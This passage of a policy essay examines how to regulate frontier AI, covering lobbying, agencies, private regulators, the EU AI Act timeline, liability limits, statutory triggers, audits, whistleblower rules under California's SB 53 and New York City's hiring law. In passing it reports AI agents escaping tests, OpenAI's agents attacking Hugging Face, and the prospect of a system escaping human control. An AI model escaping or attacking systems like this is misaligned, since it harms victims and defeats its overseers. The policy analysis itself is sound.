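The theory also explains why companies sometimes ask for regulation. A licence that a large company can afford may keep out a smaller one. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* recounts that in May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the country needed a new agency to license the most capable AI. The changes to SB 53 don't fit this version of the theory, because raising the revenue threshold to $500 million spared smaller developers the bill's heavier duties.

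Companies can also try to change who gets elected. Meta launched a super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, to resist regulation. Another super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation in February 2026.

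After the November 2026 midterm elections, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* concluded that the industry's groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well. It found little sign that AI as an issue had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign money that fails to win an election may still influence legislation beforehand, if legislators soften bills to avoid becoming targets, but these results give future legislators less reason to fear it.

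### Legislatures, agencies and courts

Scherer asked which decisions each institution was fit to make, and did not think legislators needed to become experts. John Danaher summarised Scherer's comparison of the institutions for IEET, and the table draws on both.

| | Legislatures | Agencies | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Generalists who rely on hearings, advisers and lobbyists | Specialists who work on one subject all year | Generalists who hear expert witnesses chosen by each side |
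| Flexibility | Can delegate decisions and take them back | Can take almost any form at first, but become rigid | Change the law slowly, case by case |
| Democratic mandate | Strongest, because voters elect them | Indirect, since officials are appointed | Weak, since judges should follow the law even when it is unpopular |
| Action before harm | Possible | Possible, through rules and approvals | Usually only after someone has been hurt |

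Scherer would leave some questions to legislatures, including how much risk the public should bear and whether machines should ever replace people in military or police decisions. Courts are good at finding out what happened in one case, but they learn less about the rest of the industry, and hindsight can make a risk look greater than it was.

His voluntary certification scheme would be based on an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, which would aim for AI that is "safe, secure, susceptible to human control, and aligned with human interests". Anyone who helped design an uncertified system could have to pay for all the damage it caused, not just a share.

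Danaher thought the certification scheme clever but doubted that the certificates would mean much. If an AI system can act in ways its makers didn't foresee, officials may not foresee them either. People harmed by a wrongly certified system would also lose the easier claim they would have against the maker of an uncertified one.

### Delegating the details

Legislators make laws about medicines and aircraft without being pharmacologists or engineers. Congress, for example, requires evidence that a new drug is safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration decides which trials can provide it. Legislators who don't understand AI may be able to regulate it in the same way, provided that somebody else understands it.

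Hadfield points out that drug companies and their regulators share an established science. They know which risks to look for and how to run a trial. Testers of frontier models have no such agreed methods, so an AI agency would have to develop them while already making decisions. The lack of methods is still a reason to create an agency, because a permanent staff can learn from each model in a way that a busy legislature can't.

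The agency would struggle to hire experts. Scherer observed that when a technology is new, the few people who understand it can earn far more in industry. In 2025 the maximum salary on the general federal pay scale was $195,200, and leading AI companies often advertise research jobs at more than twice that. Britain's AI Security Institute has nevertheless recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The agency would also have to keep replacing its expertise, because the ideas that dominate AI research have changed repeatedly.

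The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Hadfield and Clark blame a severe lack of funding for oversight, which government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes.

In 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* took some power away from American agencies. It ended a forty-year-old rule that courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous federal statute, and told judges to find the best reading themselves. Suppose Congress required a licence for every "new model" and a developer retrained an old one on medical data. Under the earlier rule, an AI agency could have decided whether the result was new, as long as its answer was reasonable, but now a judge could overrule even a reasonable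 answer.

Congress can avoid much of this difficulty by stating in the law that the agency may define "new model". Courts would then check only whether the agency had stayed within its authority and acted reasonably. But legislators have to anticipate which words will need defining, and this takes some of the expertise that delegation was meant to make unnecessary. Danaher's advice to write a vague definition and let regulators clarify it is therefore riskier in federal law now than when he gave it. The decision doesn't govern how California's courts interpret the state's own statutes, and it has no effect in Europe.

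The Supreme Court also requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political importance. Whether to require licenses for strong AI would very likely be such a question, so an agency that relied only on a general instruction to protect the public would risk having a court strike down its licensing system.

### Private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose to buy expertise that governments can't hire. Their "regulatory markets" would work as follows:

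1. The government sets an outcome. For biological weapons, it might be that a model must not make an attack by terrorists more likely than existing tools already do.
2. Private regulators design ways of achieving that outcome and apply for licences. The government grants one only if it finds that the applicant's methods work.
3. The law requires every developer to hire a licensed regulator, though developers may choose among them and switch.
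4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors its clients and can fine them. It might use AI to check their models continuously.
5. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

Elected officials would still make the political decision about how much risk is acceptable, while private regulators could pay competitive salaries and attract investors. The government would also supervise fewer bodies, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

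A California bill, SB 813, came close to this design in 2025. It would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and it would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary, so the bill combined Hadfield and Clark's private regulators with Scherer's incentive. The legislature did not pass it that year. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but these are only a small part of the design.

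One objection is that private regulators would compete to be lenient, since the companies they regulate would also be their customers. Credit-rating agencies had this conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage investments, and many investments with top ratings collapsed. Hadfield and Clark reply that the law shielded those agencies from liability and that no government body formally supervised them. In their scheme, a regulator that cheated would lose its licence and all its customers, and its rivals would have a reason to report it. Hadfield thinks industry would probably be no more likely to capture private regulators than public ones, and perhaps less likely.

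There is little evidence on whether competition makes private regulators lenient. Hadfield's closest comparison is FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But FINRA has no competitors, so its record doesn't help much to answer the question. Hadfield and Clark also had ties to companies that such regulators would oversee. Clark is a founder of Anthropic, and Hadfield was a policy adviser to OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

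The scheme depends on the government being able to tell a good regulator from a bad one. That is feasible for self-driving cars, because officials can count crashes, but much harder for rare catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a one in 100 chance. After ten years, the strict regulator would have a 99% chance of a clean record (0.999¹⁰) and the lenient one a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰). The government would probably find nothing to punish in either record, and developers would prefer the regulator that asked less of them.

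The small number of customers is another problem. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. The Public Press counted five Bay Area companies that SB 53 would cover. If five developers of similar size shared two regulators, one regulator would have at most two customers, and losing either could cost it half its income.

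## Writing law for a technology that changes quickly

Public agencies and private regulators both need time to write rules, and AI keeps changing while they work. This is the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, thought the gap was widening because technology was accelerating while legal oversight was "if anything, slowing down". Legislatures were often deadlocked, agencies had become slow to make rules, and courts were slow too. He expected some new technologies to have obsolete rules and others to have none.

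Changes that a statute itself requires can make parts of it outdated. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) describes how Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to update its limit on ozone pollution periodically. The same statute tied clean-up requirements to that limit without allowing for it to change, so enforcing them as written after an update would have been absurd.

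### Too early or too late

Legislators who wait until they know more about a technology may find it much harder to change. David Collingridge called this the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that while a technology is young and easy to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but once those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

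Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but so much depends on cars that change is difficult. As businesses reorganise their work around AI, it could become entrenched in the same way.

His remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at little expense. Croy objected that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to buy without some idea of which mistakes are likely. Croy also thought that with most technologies, people are somewhere between knowing nothing and learning too late. This is probably true of AI. Developers have disclosed many cases of agents escaping from tests, so lawmakers know a fair amount about that danger, but they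 know much less about what a system far beyond human ability would do.

Regulation has worked better since 1980 than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, finds that regulation of pollution and safety often started late and then caught up. For example, Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before cleaning them up. But the article counts this as a success only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. Regulators did best when a new technology caused a familiar kind of harm, as when a new engine emits gases that chemists already understand. They had more trouble with newly discovered kinds of risk and with broad, poorly defined capabilities, and strong AI presents both problems.

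*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) argues that banning strong AI would be difficult both before and after an "AGI Sputnik", an event that made it look imminent. Before such an event, governments would have to restrict useful products such as search engines and trading software without being able to say which of them led towards strong AI. A workshop of a dozen experts had tried to devise tests for such progress and reached no definite conclusion. After an AGI Sputnik, strong AI would look so valuable that some states would keep developing it while others were still negotiating. Goertzel and Pitt thought an international ban could come in time only if progress happened to stall at that point.

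This argument is much weaker against ordinary legislation. The California Assembly passed SB 53 a week after legislators heavily amended it. A legislature with a draft ready could act very quickly after a shock, but one that still had to decide what it wanted could easily lose a year.

### The EU AI Act from 2021 to 2028

The EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act, and the law will take about four more to apply in full. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, the European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, later added the chapter on general-purpose models.

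The table compares each step with what leading models could do in mathematics. The percentages are scores on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. The Decoder reported the 2026 result in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026), and OpenAI gave its target for 2028 in *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

| Date | Step in the law | What leading models could do |
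|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act, with no chapter on general-purpose models | GPT-3 solved about 5% of the MATH problems |
| June 2023 | The Parliament votes to add duties for the makers of such models | GPT-4 solved about 42% |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final Act | GPT-4o solved about 77% |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
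| August 2026 | The Commission gains powers to enforce those duties | An OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that mathematicians had left open since 1946 |
| December 2027 | Postponed duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring | Unknown |
| August 2028 | Postponed duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | Unknown, but OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |

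The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its intended use, so it had no obvious place for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later and people used for almost anything. The EU's slowness helped, because a law passed within a year would have had no chapter on general-purpose AI, the most important kind. But this was lucky timing, since reasoning models, which weaken any threshold based on training computation, appeared two months after the EU published the final Act.

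The delays came from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the Parliament adopted in June 2026. It took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The Omnibus gave companies 16 more months for standalone systems but left the main duties, such as risk management and human oversight, unchanged (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The delay for AI inside regulated products was a year. Private standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply.

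Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU had "only bought (itself) more time". The postponement also discourages companies from preparing early. Those that had prepared for August 2026 spent money early that unprepared companies saved, and both will remember this when the next deadline approaches.

But the delay did not affect the rules for the most powerful models, so it is poor evidence that the EU can't regulate strong AI in time. The Commission's powers over those models began on schedule, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Omnibus also shows that the EU can act quickly. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the Omnibus extended the Act's bans to AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. That ban began to apply on 2 December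 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect. However, everyone could see the harm and hardly anyone defended the product, and legislators have neither advantage with strong AI.

### How far forecasters underestimated AI

Legislators who want to act before a danger arrives need to know roughly when to expect it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. The general public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much.

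Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and Todd counted $100 billion by July. The revenue comparison is less reliable because the two companies have counted sales through partners differently.

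Legislators have good reason to discount what company leaders say about AI progress, because those leaders profit when investors and governments expect it to be rapid. But the leaders' predictions came close, while those of independent advisers, who have less to gain, were less accurate.

The errors also fit an older pattern in which people, even professional forecasters, find it hard to take exponential growth seriously. Winter and Bullock point out that the International Energy Agency predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

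Opponents of early regulation can cite Todd's results as proof that nobody knows enough to legislate. Supporters can answer that almost all the errors were in the same direction, so a government that waits for its advisers to become confident will probably act late. The bad forecasts are therefore a reason both to avoid detailed rules and to prepare sooner than the forecasts suggest. Eighteen months is a short record, though, and progress could still slow down. The predictions Todd scored were also about ability and revenue, which are easier to predict than harm.

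### The case for relying on existing law

Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), argues that legislators should mostly rely on existing laws to govern new technology. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws against it. The laws often look odd later. In 1901, for example, Minnesota required licences for elevator operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

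Dickinson's main argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central authority can gather the knowledge needed to direct society well. To write a good law on self-driving cars, legislators would have to know how the sensors work and how much risk people in different places would accept for convenience. People discover some of these preferences only when they have to choose. Dickinson adds that scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, after at least a century of interest in the question. He sees little hope of writing wise laws about generative AI if even that remains unsettled.

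Early statutes also cause losses that are hard to measure, such as products that companies never build because the law makes them too risky. Such laws can drive out small competitors as well. When Mississippi required social networks to check users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there.

Courts can also apply old statutes to conduct that nobody meant them to cover. Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the 1980s to punish hackers. As computers became common, some courts read it so broadly that an employee might have broken federal law by checking personal email at work. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021.

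Dickinson thinks courts can handle new technology better by applying general principles to one case at a time. American defamation law can already be applied to seemingly new problems, such as ChatGPT's false statement that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, because it has never required the defendant to have written the words. A court can ask whether the developer designed the model carelessly or left the falsehood in place after learning of it.

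Accidents are harder for courts to judge, because it may be impossible to explain why a self-driving car swerved. Under an old doctrine, courts can still presume that a defendant was careless if that kind of accident rarely happens without carelessness. The leading case, from 1863, concerned a barrel of flour that fell on a pedestrian. Courts could also make manufacturers pay without proof of fault, or compare the harm a system causes with the average for people and machines doing the same task.

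He concedes that new technology sometimes requires new law, though he thinks such law should be rare, modest and general. He also concedes that some victims could not prove that anyone was at fault, and he would have most of them rely on private insurance. Finally, he accepts that broad standards, such as reasonable care, suit new technology better than precise rules, so his argument is much stronger against a fixed computation threshold than against a general duty to test models carefully.

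The best recent evidence for Dickinson's view is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies mainly on old, general laws and not on SB 53. But the attorney general sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and no court has ruled yet. Dickinson's own example of computer fraud also counts against him. It shows how a statute can become outdated, but federal courts disagreed about that statute's meaning for decades before the Supreme Court settled the question, and AI will probably change too quickly for courts to take that long.

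### Harm that courts cannot repair

The main argument for acting early is that courts usually act after someone has been hurt. Money and a correction can repair much of the damage from a false statement about a mayor, but a remedy after the fact would not work if an AI system helped to start a pandemic or permanently escaped human control.

The threat of a lawsuit may still deter a developer, but not enough when the harm could exceed what the developer owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $5 billion. Liability would give it no reason to spend $20 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent $100 billion in expected harm.

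Winter and Bullock add that hardly anyone would take a hands-off approach to nuclear weapons, letting private citizens buy them and relying on lawsuits to deal with misuse. If strong AI has comparable military uses, some regulation is inevitable, and they expect an unprepared government to regulate hastily and badly. Companies therefore have their own reasons to want competent regulators in place before an emergency. Skladany also argues in *Adaptive AI Laws* that problems are harder to stop once they have gained momentum, because they involve more people and take more resources to fix.

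Those who favour restraint in regulation reply that precaution can also kill people. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations caused 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010. The projected death toll from the Chernobyl nuclear disaster is about 4,000. If strict rules kept nuclear plants from replacing coal, they may have caused far more deaths than they prevented. Strong AI might prevent a pandemic or a war, and a law that delayed it would delay those benefits. Dickinson would add that people have often imagined disasters that never came, and that nobody can weigh a speculative danger against inventions that don't exist yet. Courts can also sometimes forbid dangerous conduct before it causes injury, though someone has to know about the danger and bring a case.

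This reply is a strong argument against a ban or a licensing system, which could prevent a great deal of useful work, but a weak one against duties to report. Winter and Bullock estimate that the abandoned federal reporting rule would have required each company to send one email every few months, which probably would not have prevented any invention. Past false alarms about novels, comic books and elevators are also weak evidence about the risks of strong AI, which, unlike them, might kill everyone.

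### Building change into a statute

A legislature can act early and still allow for its own mistakes if it makes the law easy to correct, as Collingridge advised. It can do this in several ways, each of which gives someone the power to change the law or to block a change.

| Method | Who decides | How fast it works | How people could abuse it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties triggered by events | Legislators choose the trigger in advance | At once, if someone detects the event | A developer could stay just below the trigger | EU, California and New York, through compute thresholds |
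| Thresholds an agency can alter | An agency, within limits set by legislators | Usually months | Officials could favour some companies or extend their own power | EU; California removed a similar power from SB 53 |
| Expiry dates | The legislature in office on that date | Only when the date arrives | Opponents could end a useful law by stalling | EU, for the Commission's power to amend parts of the Act |
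| Scheduled reviews | An agency recommends and legislators decide | Often years | Legislators could ignore the results | EU and California |
| Emergency powers | The government | Days | A government could punish a company it disliked | United States, through export controls |

Skladany argues that legislators should prepare for many possible futures by passing laws now whose duties take effect only when certain conditions are met. If AI caused heavy job losses, for example, extra unemployment benefits would begin automatically, and safety rules would become stricter as models became more capable. Skladany does not think companies' voluntary promises of this kind are enough, because they don't bind every developer, carry no penalties and let each company decide what is safe enough.

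Choosing the trigger years ahead is difficult. If legislators in early 2025 had required outside audits once any model scored 50% on FrontierMath, anyone who shared Todd's forecast would have expected the requirement to take effect in 2027 at the earliest. It would have taken effect by September 2026, perhaps before there were enough auditors. A trigger that goes off early is still better than one that never does, such as a test that developers learn to fail on purpose.

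Someone also has to confirm that the triggering event has happened. In 2025 the Commission proposed that the EU's high-risk duties should start once the necessary standards were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final law kept only the dates, which are less flexible but give companies certainty.

Legislators could instead write a formula into the law to keep up with better algorithms. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that fell by two-thirds each year, for example, would reach about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. Nobody would have to amend the law, but the threshold would be wrong if algorithms improved faster or slower than legislators had assumed.

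Letting an agency change the threshold deals with that problem. Winter and Bullock recommend this, using SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in training costs as an example. Within months of the bill's passage, DeepSeek released R1, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model R1 was built on. Lawmakers would have needed a new bill to change the threshold.

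In Europe, the Commission can change the computation threshold, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. Other parts of the AI Act are harder to change. Changing the threshold can't settle when a modified model counts as a new one, which Winter and Bullock note is unclear because the Act's duties attach to models and not to the companies that make them.

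Agencies can be slow too. Dickinson writes that American agencies have become reluctant to make rules at all, because each one requires long analysis and invites a lawsuit. Winter and Bullock accept that agencies are less accountable to voters than legislatures are. Legislators could reduce both problems by letting an agency move the threshold only within a fixed range, such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The agency would have less to justify, and it would not control the scope of the whole law.

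Marchant's remedies include expiry dates and compulsory reviews. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law, but its effect depends heavily on what happens if they do nothing. The Commission's power to amend parts of the AI Act lasts five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, so a deadlock preserves the power. Automatic renewal makes sense for a duty to report accidents, which does little harm if it lasts too long. A ban on research should probably end unless legislators vote to keep it, because a mistaken ban does more damage the longer it lasts.

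Reviews are the weakest method because nobody has to act on them. The Commission must consider each year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses, but it evaluates the whole Act only every four years. In about four years, models went from solving 5% of school mathematics competition problems to reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Digital Omnibus, the first major revision of how the Act takes effect, came from a political argument about competitiveness, well before the first full evaluation was due.

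The government can use emergency powers much faster than a legislature can pass a law. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). But Congress created export controls to keep technology from foreign rivals, and they don't specify which models a developer may release at home.

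Rules are also fragile when they rely on a law written for another purpose. The Biden administration based its reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry for national defence. Some conservatives objected that the law did not authorise such a rule, and the rule did not survive the change of president. Congress could instead write an emergency power specifically for AI. The power might let officials halt a release for 30 days if they gave written reasons, and require a judge's approval for any extension. This would allow time to test a suspicious model without effectively banning it.

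## Finding out whether developers comply

Officials can't use their power to halt a release if they don't know about it. If McGinnis was right that AI research is much easier to hide than work on a nuclear bomb, they often wouldn't know. He doubted that international inspectors could verify even a ban on nuclear bombs, and he pointed out that the institutions doing AI research in 2010 were "no richer than colleges".

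### Whether a developer could hide

Scherer first strengthened this argument by pointing out that anyone with a computer and an internet connection could contribute to AI from a garage or a dorm room, often anonymously. On one day in April 2015, for example, nine people in at least four countries made nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. But he expected the most important work to happen in large, visible organisations, because they have more money and staff. If computing power proved crucial, he added, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years.

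Computing power proved crucial. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, in 100 days would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed, which is realistic for training. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost for GPT-4 in 2023.

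Staying at the frontier costs far more than a single training run, and operations of that size are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build.

The number of large training projects is small but growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models fell below the threshold suggests that outsiders' estimates tend to be too high. There will also be fewer developers than models, because several of the models will come from the same company. A regulator could know every frontier developer by name today,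 though that may be harder in 2030.

Scherer was therefore right about who leads the field, but his reply has limits. Epoch AI estimates that the world has the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, so the 29,000 in the example are about one in every 700 of them. A secret training run could use a small part of a large cloud company's data centres, and perhaps only that company would notice it.

Catching up is also much cheaper than leading. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training of released models. Much of the rest went on finding out what works, and followers who learn what works can avoid most of that expense. The best open-weight model is only six to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and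 someone with modest equipment can download such a model and alter it in private. So although people can't train frontier models in a garage, they can do more and more there with slightly older ones.

Even for the largest companies, Scherer's reply shows only that a regulator can identify whom to watch. OpenAI was easy to find in the summer of 2026, but hardly anyone outside the company knew that its agents had escaped until OpenAI and the victim said so.

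### How a regulator learns of a breach

| Source of information | What it can reveal | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own reports | Accidents and risks that only the developer has seen | The developer, by deciding that an event doesn't qualify |
| Published documents | Whether the company did what it promised | The developer, by writing vaguely or leaving things out |
| Outside audits | Whether practice inside the company matches its documents | The developer, by restricting access or choosing a lenient auditor |
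| Whistleblowers | What managers have hidden, even from auditors | Employers who punish staff, and legislators who protect too few of them |
| Inspections and subpoenas | Records that nobody volunteered | Companies that delay, and legislators who don't grant the power |

California relies mostly on developers' own reports and documents. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent threat, they must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to the California Assembly analysis. Incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and developers' summaries of the risks from using their models internally are all exempt from public records law, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters.

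Companies have a reason not to report themselves. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of a New York City law on hiring software, cites economists who found that firms disclose results only when disclosure harms them less than silence. It also describes "deliberate ignorance", in which a firm avoids collecting information that could get it into trouble. SB 53 is vulnerable to this because its 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident. A company that monitors its agents badly will discover fewer incidents and have less to report.

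Outside audits should help with both problems, since an auditor can examine what the company would rather not. SB 53 doesn't require audits, but Illinois will require them every year from 2028. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. This carries out a voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House in September, so a company that backed out would not be breaking the law.

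The accord's minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. Without those standards, an auditor can only check whether a company follows its own rules, however vague they are.

Auditors' access to a system matters at least as much as the standards they apply. Mission Local points out that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had access only because OpenAI allowed it. New York City's auditors also had limited access. Most employers lease their hiring software, so neither the employer nor the auditor it hires can usually see the vendor's training data or how the system works internally. An audit law therefore needs to specify what the auditor may see and who decides if the company objects.

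Inspection powers are the most direct way to find out whether developers comply. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and, if they are not enough, test the model, with access to the source code where necessary. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas, although he complains that OpenAI obstructed his. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Even with strong powers, officials make slow progress if they don't know what to ask for, and they often need someone inside the company to tell them.

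### Whistleblowers under SB 53

The California report by Bommasani and colleagues recommended whistleblower protections for contractors and outside parties as well as employees. An early draft of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but amendments in the first days of September 2025 removed them. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law now covers only employees in critical safety roles, and protects them only if someone has already been hurt or if they foresee a catastrophe.

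LawAI reads the law more generously, and its reading seems closer to the text. SB 53 works with California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. That includes a breach of SB 53, such as a false statement about safety or a failure to follow the published framework. The narrower category of "covered employees", who are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, matters only when the company has broken no law. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

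The table applies this reading to some invented cases.

| What the worker reports | Safety employee | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company broke its own published framework | Protected | Protected | Probably not protected |
| An escaped model might kill 60 people, but the company has broken no law | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| An escaped model might kill 20 people, but the company has broken no law | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

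The threshold in the last row is hard to defend. An engineer can't be expected to work out whether a new kind of danger would kill 49 people or 51, and one who is unsure will probably say nothing. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". New York's existing law has no such threshold. The federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which the newspaper compared with SB 53, protect contractors and employees who report any safety hazard.

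Leaving out contractors is a serious gap too, because AI companies often hire them to attack models and look for dangerous abilities. It is also unclear which employees count as "covered". According to LawAI, the term might include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and a court may have to decide.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing. He argued that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly, and that companies feared for their trade secrets. Companies do have secrets worth protecting, but this is a weak reason to exclude contractors, who already know them. Reporting to the attorney general also doesn't make the secrets public.

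Protecting whistleblowers from dismissal may not be enough. William Saunders, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff could lose all their shares in the company unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it. SB 53 protects pay and benefits but does not mention shares. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though the employee can also sue for damages.

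The act's internal channel may prove more useful. Large developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously, tell those employees every month how the company is responding, and inform the board every quarter. Directors would then find it hard to claim they didn't know. But if a danger involves no violation of the law, LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a report about it, so an employee could take a real risk and achieve very little.

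### What New York City's hiring law showed

The evidence about compliance is much better for an older, narrower AI law, New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check those tools for bias by race and sex every year. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

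For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

These numbers don't prove that any employer broke the law, even though they look like widespread disobedience. The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if, for example, its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only the one that relied on it more heavily would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and nobody outside can see how it weighs the scores.

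Compliance with the audit rule would be 100% if only 18 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covered, but 9% if 200 did. The students could not tell which figure was closer to the truth because they didn't know how many employers the law covered. Some employers may have had no such tool, some may never have heard of the law, and others may have sent notices by email. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law doesn't cover.

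The published audits may also make the tools look fairer than they are. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the most-selected group, so if it passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7. American regulators usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may really be that fair, but an employer with a bad result had good reason not to publish it. Publishing could invite a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost much more than the city's maximum fine for not publishing, about $547,500 a year.

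The city did little to check compliance. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints, and the law gave it no power to look for violations. But applicants rarely know what software employers used to assess them, so they have little basis for complaining. Auditors from the state comptroller's office made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

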